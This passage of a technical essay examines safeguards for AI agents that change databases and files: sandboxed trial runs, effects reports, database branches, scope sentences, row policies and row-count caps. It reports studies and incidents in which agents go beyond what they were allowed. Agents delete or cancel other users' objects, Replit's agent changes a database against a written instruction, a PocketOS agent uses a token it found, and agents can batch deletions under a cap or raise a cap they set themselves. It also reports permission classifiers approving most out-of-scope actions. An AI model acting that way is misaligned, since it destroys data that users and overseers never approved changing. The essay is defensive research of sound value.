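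This is plausible because an agent that chose a command for a reason may be inclined to see its results as part of the job, as with the deleted source code. Undoing changes afterward also disrupted the work more. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the tasks with YoloFS and 60.8% with Caper, which undid only the blocked command and explained why.

But the comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. The researchers rebuilt the parts of YoloFS that the agent uses and scored the staged files before any user reviewed them, so the test left out user review, YoloFS's last safeguard. Their version blocked nothing, which suggests that it also lacked the permission prompts. That may matter on SABER, where YoloFS did slightly worse than no reviewer. The researchers attribute that result to credentials that can't be recalled once sent.

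Another difference is that GLM-5.3-Flash judged its own work under YoloFS, while Caper used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. Harm still occurred in 33.3% of tasks when the weaker approver saw the observed effects, so much of Caper's advantage could come from its judge being better, not only from its being independent.

### Effects outside the copy

Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email or bring back a job deleted through a web service. *Cordon* (2026) therefore distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from messages and remote calls, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for with a second action. *Atomix* (2026) holds irreversible actions until the agent's work is ready to commit.

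Holding an action back works for an email but not for a request whose response the command needs. The earlier one-line command fetches a list of idle jobs and deletes each one. With the network off, the list request fails, so the command deletes nothing. The effects report would show one failed connection, although the real command might delete thousands of jobs. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records requests and returns placeholder responses, but the number of deletions would then depend on the placeholder. To get the right count, the proxy would have to let the list request through and hold back only the deletions.

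A command run in a copy of a directory can also reach files outside the copy. Wang and Zheng (2026) present BranchFS in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. It gives each agent its own branch of a workspace, but they acknowledge that a symbolic link with an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real files. A cleanup script that followed such links could delete a live project during a trial run. YoloFS avoids this by covering the whole filesystem.

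*DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if a system restores only the files, a running process may still have contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine keeps memory and disk consistent, but takes 0.2 to 2 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for a snapshot of the disk alone.

### When a trial doesn't predict the real run

Caper keeps the result of the run it inspected, which avoids one source of error. If a command runs first on a separate copy and then again on the real system, the second run may affect different objects, because the data may have changed or the command may depend on the time or on random numbers.

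Some systems speed up agents by running a likely next command early and reusing the result. *AOSpec* (2026) reuses a result only if the agent proposes exactly the same command and the environment is still the version that the early run started from. A reviewer could use the same test to check whether an approval was out of date. The test covers only file inputs, so it wouldn't detect a change on a remote server.

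A system can also check the real run. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, which compares an operation's lasting changes with the approved ones before they are committed. On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch let every clean run through and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberate fault. The approved outcomes in that test were written in advance, which is harder to do for a vague request to clean something up.

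Some effects happen too late for either check to detect. A script that schedules a nightly cleanup may change one small file during the trial and delete thousands of files a week later. Caper instructs the approver to look for such delayed behavior, but the effects report can't count deletions that haven't happened yet.

### Fitting a large change into a short report

In the junction accident, the script deleted 55,550 files. At 80 bytes per path, a full list would be about 4.4 MB, more than 500 times Caper's limit. When a report grows too long, Caper first shortens the list of files that the command read, grouping them by directory and then replacing them with counts. It summarizes the changes last. Caper keeps the number of omitted events in the report.

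An approver would therefore probably learn that the deletion was huge, which the command's text doesn't show, but might not learn that the deleted files included the live project's history. The danger is greater when the approver expects a large total. If the user asked the agent to delete 50,000 cache files, a summary showing 50,001 deletions looks fine, even if the extra file is the only copy of an encryption key.

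The SABER results provide little evidence about this. The median report was 0.9 KB and 95% were 2.6 KB or smaller, so Caper rarely had to leave anything out to meet its 4 KiB target.

### Branches for databases

A production database usually runs on another server, so a snapshot of the agent's container doesn't include it. Some databases offer branches, which are writable copies that share unchanged data with the original. An agent could run the shop's faulty delete on a branch and then compare the tables to find the missing orders and the order lines that the cascade removed.

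A transaction can do some of this, but a branch lasts from one tool call to the next and doesn't make other users wait for locks. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a table of customers. The agent creates one branch to add the new column and a second, based on the first, to fill it in. Test queries show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent abandons the second branch, starts another from the first and tries new thresholds. The original database never contains the bad values.

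Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that on Neon, a PostgreSQL service, agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. According to Neon, Replit's App History uses Neon branches to save an app's code and data together at every checkpoint, so a user can restore both at once.

The available products have different weaknesses. In tests by Ang and colleagues, Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch, partly because it starts a new computing instance for each one and partly because of network delays. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. A reviewer who needs one short-lived branch per risky statement would avoid the worst slowdowns. Dolt also has built-in commands to compare and merge branches. On Neon, the agent would have to write its own queries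 to find which rows had changed. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database almost instantly on some filesystems, but only after disconnecting everyone who is using the original, which rules it out for most live systems.

Replacing the live database with the branch to apply an approved change would lose any orders customers placed while the agent was working on the branch. Running the statement again on production is usually safer, in a guarded transaction with an accepted range of row counts based on the number of rows changed on the branch.

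## Stating and enforcing limits on scope

A count or trial run shows what a command would do, but to judge the result, a reviewer also needs to know what the agent was allowed to do. A limit can specify how many objects the agent may change, or which ones, for instance by owner, environment or path. It can be a written statement that agents and reviewers read, or a rule that a database or harness enforces.

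| | Stated in words | Enforced by a system |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects | "Delete only orders from closed accounts" | A login that works only on the staging database |
| How many | "Ask me if more than 500 orders match" | A database that rejects any delete of more than 500 rows |

### What one sentence of scope changed

The best evidence on stated limits comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested the permission classifiers in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source coding agent Qwen Code in November 2026. They ran each product on the 128 tasks from AmPermBench, the benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests on which auto mode had done badly in April. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions and 217 authorized ones.

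The classifier in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorized ones. The corresponding figures were 80% and 31% for Qwen Code, and 93% and 10% for Codex. None of the three classifiers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only that user's files. The request doesn't mention ownership, so the classifier has no stated basis for flagging the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files.

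A stronger model doesn't reliably make up for a missing rule. With stronger classifier models, misses rose slightly, from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

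The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its scope and had the original classifiers judge the same actions again. For one cleanup, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the `dev` environment that belonged to the user alex and the `auth` component, without listing those files.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, with scope sentence | False blocks, original request | False blocks, with scope sentence |
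|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The abstract applies these miss rates to the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but the underlying counts cover all 143. The original-request rates differ from those in the first test because the classifiers can give different answers for the same action. Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

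Most safety measures that catch more bad actions also block more good ones. Here both kinds of error fell, as one would expect if the classifiers had previously lacked a clear statement of the rule.

The scope sentence had an even larger effect on the agents. When all three products reran the 128 chores with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's chores, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of chores that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code left many chores unfinished because it kept trying to write to a memory file and its harness denied the writes.

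Zero in 384 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, even if the runs were independent. The runs also covered only four kinds of chore.

### Why tool outputs helped only once the rule was explicit

Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the 143 out-of-scope actions, using the same procedure for each model. They varied the request and the other input they gave the models.

| Information given to the model | Missed, original request | Missed, with scope sentence |
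|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current owner, status and so on | 59% | 1% |

Suppose an agent proposes canceling job 4812, and an earlier query showed that the job belongs to Sam. If the user never limited the task to their own jobs, Sam's ownership doesn't determine whether the agent may cancel the job. If the user did set that limit, the classifier can detect the violation only if it has the query's output.

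The job cancellations in the study fit this explanation. The models missed 55% of the out-of-scope cancellations under the original request, 60% with the scope sentence alone, and 4% with both the sentence and the tool outputs. Claude Code and Qwen Code don't give their classifiers tool outputs, and five of Qwen Code's seven remaining misses were cancellations that identified a job only by its number.

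The same reasoning probably applies to counts, although the study didn't test them. A reviewer who learns that a filter selects 119,100 orders can object with confidence only if the request shows that the user expected a few hundred.

### Actions that passed although the reviewer thought them unauthorized

Codex's reviewer rates each action on how clearly the user authorized it and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope sentences, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In its written reasons, it described 15 of those 16 as reversible, limited or small.

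This is partly reasonable, because stopping work over a trivial and reversible change can be more disruptive than the change itself. But a reviewer can easily misjudge whether a command is small, and an agent can make many small unauthorized changes. Yang and colleagues recommend that approval rules state how authorization and risk combine. One simple rule would be to ask the user whenever the authorization rating is low, whatever the risk.

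### The answer key, and incomplete statements

The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key. They needed only eight sentences, combined with the requests, to correctly label all 389 pairs of request and target in the recorded actions. The results therefore show what happens when the user states the rule completely and correctly. A real user might forget a condition, or not know that a colleague's jobs share the same ticket numbers. Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken statements.

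A partial statement of scope may even do harm. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 96 of the same benchmark's prompts with an added sentence that explained only which environment the user meant. The agents stopped less often to ask and acted more often. In a setup where one model planned each step and a smaller one wrote the commands, the number of runs with an unauthorized change rose from 10 to 29. With a single agent, the number hardly changed, from 15 to 14. Across the setups, 40–49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong object.

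Standing rules can also benefit from more detail. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, gave 23 models one-sentence definitions of risky actions, such as permanent deletion, then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With the examples, every model caught more risky actions, and 21 had fewer false alarms. Jev 1.14's detection rate for rule violations rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The test cases were synthetic, and Beno's company makes a product of this kind. The labels also followed the fuller rules, so this experiment has a milder form of the answer-key problem.

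None of Yang and colleagues' scope sentences included a number. For the shop's closed accounts, a fuller instruction might be: "In the production database, delete only orders whose customer is in `old_accounts`. I expect about 340, so ask me before deleting more than 500." Users often won't know the number in advance, so the agent could count the orders first and draft the sentence for them to confirm. But a hurried user might approve a bad draft as readily as a bad command.

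### Restricting which objects the agent can reach

A stated limit works only if the model follows it. SaaStr's founder told Replit's agent in writing to make no changes without permission, but it changed the database anyway. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries and runs them over a read-only connection, so the database rejects any write the model produces. The paper calls this "strictly more reliable" than prompt instructions alone.

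An agent that has to write data needs a narrower restriction. The simplest is a login that works in only one environment. If the staging login doesn't exist on the production server, an agent that confuses the two servers gets an error instead of deleting the production data. This works only if the agent has no other credentials, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found.

Limiting an agent to one environment doesn't protect anything inside that environment. Ordinary permissions don't protect data either when the task needs the dangerous operation. Kaya and colleagues found that restricted accounts protected original data only when those accounts couldn't perform the operation that caused the loss.

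PostgreSQL can also restrict individual rows. An administrator could add this policy for the agent's login:

```sql
CREATE POLICY closed_only ON orders
FOR DELETE TO cleanup_agent
USING (customer_id IN (SELECT a.account_id FROM old_accounts a));
```

The administrator would also have to switch on row security for the table and add a policy that lets the login read orders. After that, even `DELETE FROM orders` would remove only the 340 orders from closed accounts, because the database adds the policy's condition to whatever the agent writes. The policy doesn't cover `TRUNCATE`, so the login shouldn't have permission to use it.

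The drawback is that somebody has to write the right filter before the agent does. For a one-off cleanup, writing that filter is most of the work. If the agent writes the policy too, it may make the same mistake in both the policy and its own filter.

### Rules that require a filter

A simpler rule is to reject any update or delete without a `WHERE` clause. PlanetScale, a database hosting company, offers this for PostgreSQL. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, requires the clause on every update and delete. But the clause doesn't have to exclude any rows, and Google Cloud tells users to write `WHERE true` to update a whole table.

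He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, include the same requirement in a system that checks an agent's plan before it starts and each tool call before it runs. Their rule is a plain text test: a query that contains `DELETE` or `UPDATE` must also contain `WHERE`. The word can be in the wrong place, as in this update:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET discount = (SELECT max_discount FROM regions WHERE name = 'TR');
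```

The `WHERE` belongs to the subquery, so the statement changes all 120,000 orders and still passes the text test. A rule that parses the statement can catch this.

Soteria's other rules include bans on deleting Kubernetes resources in any namespace whose name contains "prod" and on running `rm -rf`. These are also proxies. The first rule doesn't protect a live namespace called `shop-live`, and the second blocks deleting ten build files just as it blocks deleting a home directory.

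In tests on 207 tasks with four models, agents using Soteria never broke a rule, while agents without it broke many. But an agent can follow a rule requiring a `WHERE` clause and still empty a table by using a filter that is always true.

MySQL's safe-updates mode, which users turn on with `--safe-updates`, is stricter. According to MySQL's manual, an update or delete then needs a condition on a key column (one that the database has indexed), a `LIMIT` clause, or both. This should stop the shop's always-true filter, which doesn't mention any column of `orders`. But a condition on a key can still match every row.

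The mode also limits `SELECT` results to 1,000 rows, but it doesn't limit how many rows a statement can change. The mode can reject a correct statement, too. For example, if a key column contains text and the filter compares it with a number, MySQL may not use the index and will then report an error.

`LIMIT` is a poor substitute for a cap. Suppose an agent adds `LIMIT 500` to the delete that takes its column from the wrong table. The filter matches 119,100 orders, and MySQL deletes 500 of them and reports success. If the choice is effectively random, only one or two of those will be orders the user wanted to delete. The reported count of 500 also looks plausible for a task that should have removed 340.

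### Caps that cancel the whole change

A proper cap cancels any change that exceeds it. PostgREST, a program that gives applications access to a PostgreSQL database over the web, lets the caller set one for each request. In an example from PostgREST's *Prefer Header*, a request to delete 14 rows with `max-affected=10` fails with the message "The query affects 14 rows". The caller must also ask for strict handling, because PostgREST otherwise ignores the cap.

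Liquibase, a tool for managing database changes, has a check for updates that would affect more than a set number of rows, 50 by default. Microsoft Entra Connect copies a company's user accounts to Microsoft's cloud. If a synchronization would delete more than 500 objects, it stops before deleting any and emails the administrator. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can write a trigger that counts the rows a delete removed and, if there are too many, raises an error that undoes the delete.

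The next table applies a cap of 500 to the shop's task, along with the `WHERE` rule and the row policy.

| Filter | Orders selected | Rule requiring `WHERE` | Cap of 500 | Row policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 340 | Allows | Allows | Deletes the right 340 |
| Missing | 120,000 | Stops | Stops | Deletes the right 340 |
| Always true | 120,000 | Allows | Stops | Deletes the right 340 |
| Join too loose | 31,000 | Allows | Stops | Deletes the right 340 |
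| Column from the wrong table | 119,100 | Allows | Stops | Deletes the right 340 |
| Customer numbers from an old system | 352 | Allows | Allows | Deletes the wrong 352 |

The cap stops every mistake much larger than the task, and whoever sets it doesn't need to know which orders should be deleted. If each wrongly deleted order costs 50 cents, the cap lowers the most one statement can cost from $60,000 to $250.

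But it doesn't check whether the 340 orders are the right ones. The row policy doesn't help with the old customer numbers either, because it relies on the same outdated list.

### Why a cap needs a running total

A cap on each call doesn't limit what many calls do together. An agent could delete all 120,000 orders in 240 batches of 500, and every batch would be within the cap. The agent might do this without trying to avoid the cap, because splitting a large change into batches is standard advice that it may follow when it sees a "too many rows" error.

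Some databases require this. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper about an Amazon database, explains that one transaction can modify at most 3,000 rows, because large writes slow down other users. A change to all the shop's orders would take at least 40 transactions. The limit doesn't protect against a wrong filter.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated the problem with purchasing agents. Each of 50 agents could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order stayed within the $50,000 limit, but total exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the tolerable amount.

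A shared ledger kept the total within the limit in every run of this test. Before each order, the system reserved part of the budget, and it rejected the order if too little was left. A simpler safeguard halted the agents only after losses reached the limit. Losses exceeded the limit by 3% when its loss data was immediate, and reached 2.2 times the limit when the data was late. The arithmetic carries over to databases, but the exact figures don't, because the purchases were simulated and the prices invented.

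For the shop, the ledger could let the agent delete up to 500 orders over the whole task. After the agent deletes the 340, it has 160 left, so an attempt to delete 200 more fails. The harness or the database should keep this total, since an agent may lose track of it over a long session.

An agent and the sub-agents it delegates work to need to share one limit. If ten sub-agents each had a separate limit of 500 orders, together they could delete 5,000. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent inherits its parent's partly used budget, and the system updates that budget before each action.

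The period the total covers also matters. Entra Connect synchronizes every 30 minutes, and Microsoft explains that its deletion threshold covers the deletions seen in that time. A fault that removed 400 accounts in each run would never reach the threshold of 500, but it could remove 19,200 accounts in a day.

A limit on the number of rows treats a cache entry and a customer's only invoice alike. Mohammadi instead counts each action toward the limit by its estimated loss after any recovery, so the limit depends on good estimates. In simulations, 32% of runs exceeded the limit when the estimates were half what they should have been. When the estimates were four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed purchases by value.

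### What limits cost legitimate work

People often have good reasons to change thousands of things at once. In the blog post *Deletion threshold in Office 365 or Azure AD Connect* (2016), an administrator describes a planned removal of more than 600 accounts, which had no effect. The administrator forced new synchronizations and restarted the server before noticing a status message about the 500-object deletion threshold. An error that gave the limit and the number of attempted deletions would have avoided most of that work.

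A fixed cap can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the shop's filters are wrong, and that half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones select more than 500 rows. The cap would stop about 6% of changes, but roughly five in six of those would be correct, so users would soon learn to override it without checking.

A limit based on the task works much better. If correct filters exceed it as rarely as assumed earlier, about nine in ten stops would catch real mistakes. The agent or user has to estimate the size of each change, but they need that estimate anyway to make a count useful.

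Other restrictions vary in how much they interfere with legitimate work. In Kaya and colleagues' database study, restricted accounts reduced success on harmless tasks by at most nine percentage points on any engine where the researchers could measure the effect, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But those accounts blocked changes to a table's structure even when the user had asked for them.

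Soteria had a larger effect in one of its tests, which included the database and Kubernetes rules. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the 43 tasks with no enforcement and 19% with Soteria. However, without enforcement it broke at least one rule in most of the tasks it completed. The share of tasks it completed without breaking any rule rose from 12% to 19% with Soteria. Many of the rules had nothing to do with scope, such as a requirement to read a file back after writing it, so the drop in completions doesn't measure the effect of scope limits alone.

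With a running total, one large job can also use up the allowance for everything after it. In Mohammadi's simulation, ordinary purchases stalled after the rush until the budget reset. Doubling the budget left more room, but then 33% of runs exceeded what the company could tolerate.

### Raising a limit for one task

When a large change is legitimate, the user can approve an exception for that change and leave the normal limit in place. In Microsoft's Entra provisioning service, after the threshold stops a batch of deletions, the administrator can inspect the logs and then reject the deletions or select "Allow deletes". Microsoft says this choice accepts the deletions that triggered the threshold. Mohammadi's design similarly records an approved exception in a separate account. In the simulation, a limited number of these exceptions restored 93% of the ordinary purchases after a rush and added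 $75,000 of recorded exposure.

A limit is weaker if the agent can lift it without asking the user. PlanetScale lets a database session turn off the `WHERE` rule for a single transaction, after which the rule returns. This is convenient for a person, but an agent using the same session could turn the rule off too. In PostgREST, the caller sets the cap for each request, so an agent that writes its own requests also sets its own cap. Such a cap still catches mistakes if the agent sets it before counting, but an agent that gets an error may raise it. A harness could prevent this by setting the cap itself and accepting a higher one only from the user.

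The exception should also be narrow. Suppose the user wants a currency code on all 120,000 orders. An update cap of 500 would block this, so the user raises it to 120,000 for one run and leaves the cap on deletions at 500. PostgreSQL can also restrict which columns a login can update, so the administrator can allow changes only to `currency`. If that column is new and empty, a wrong filter can't overwrite existing data, and the agent can clear the column and try again.
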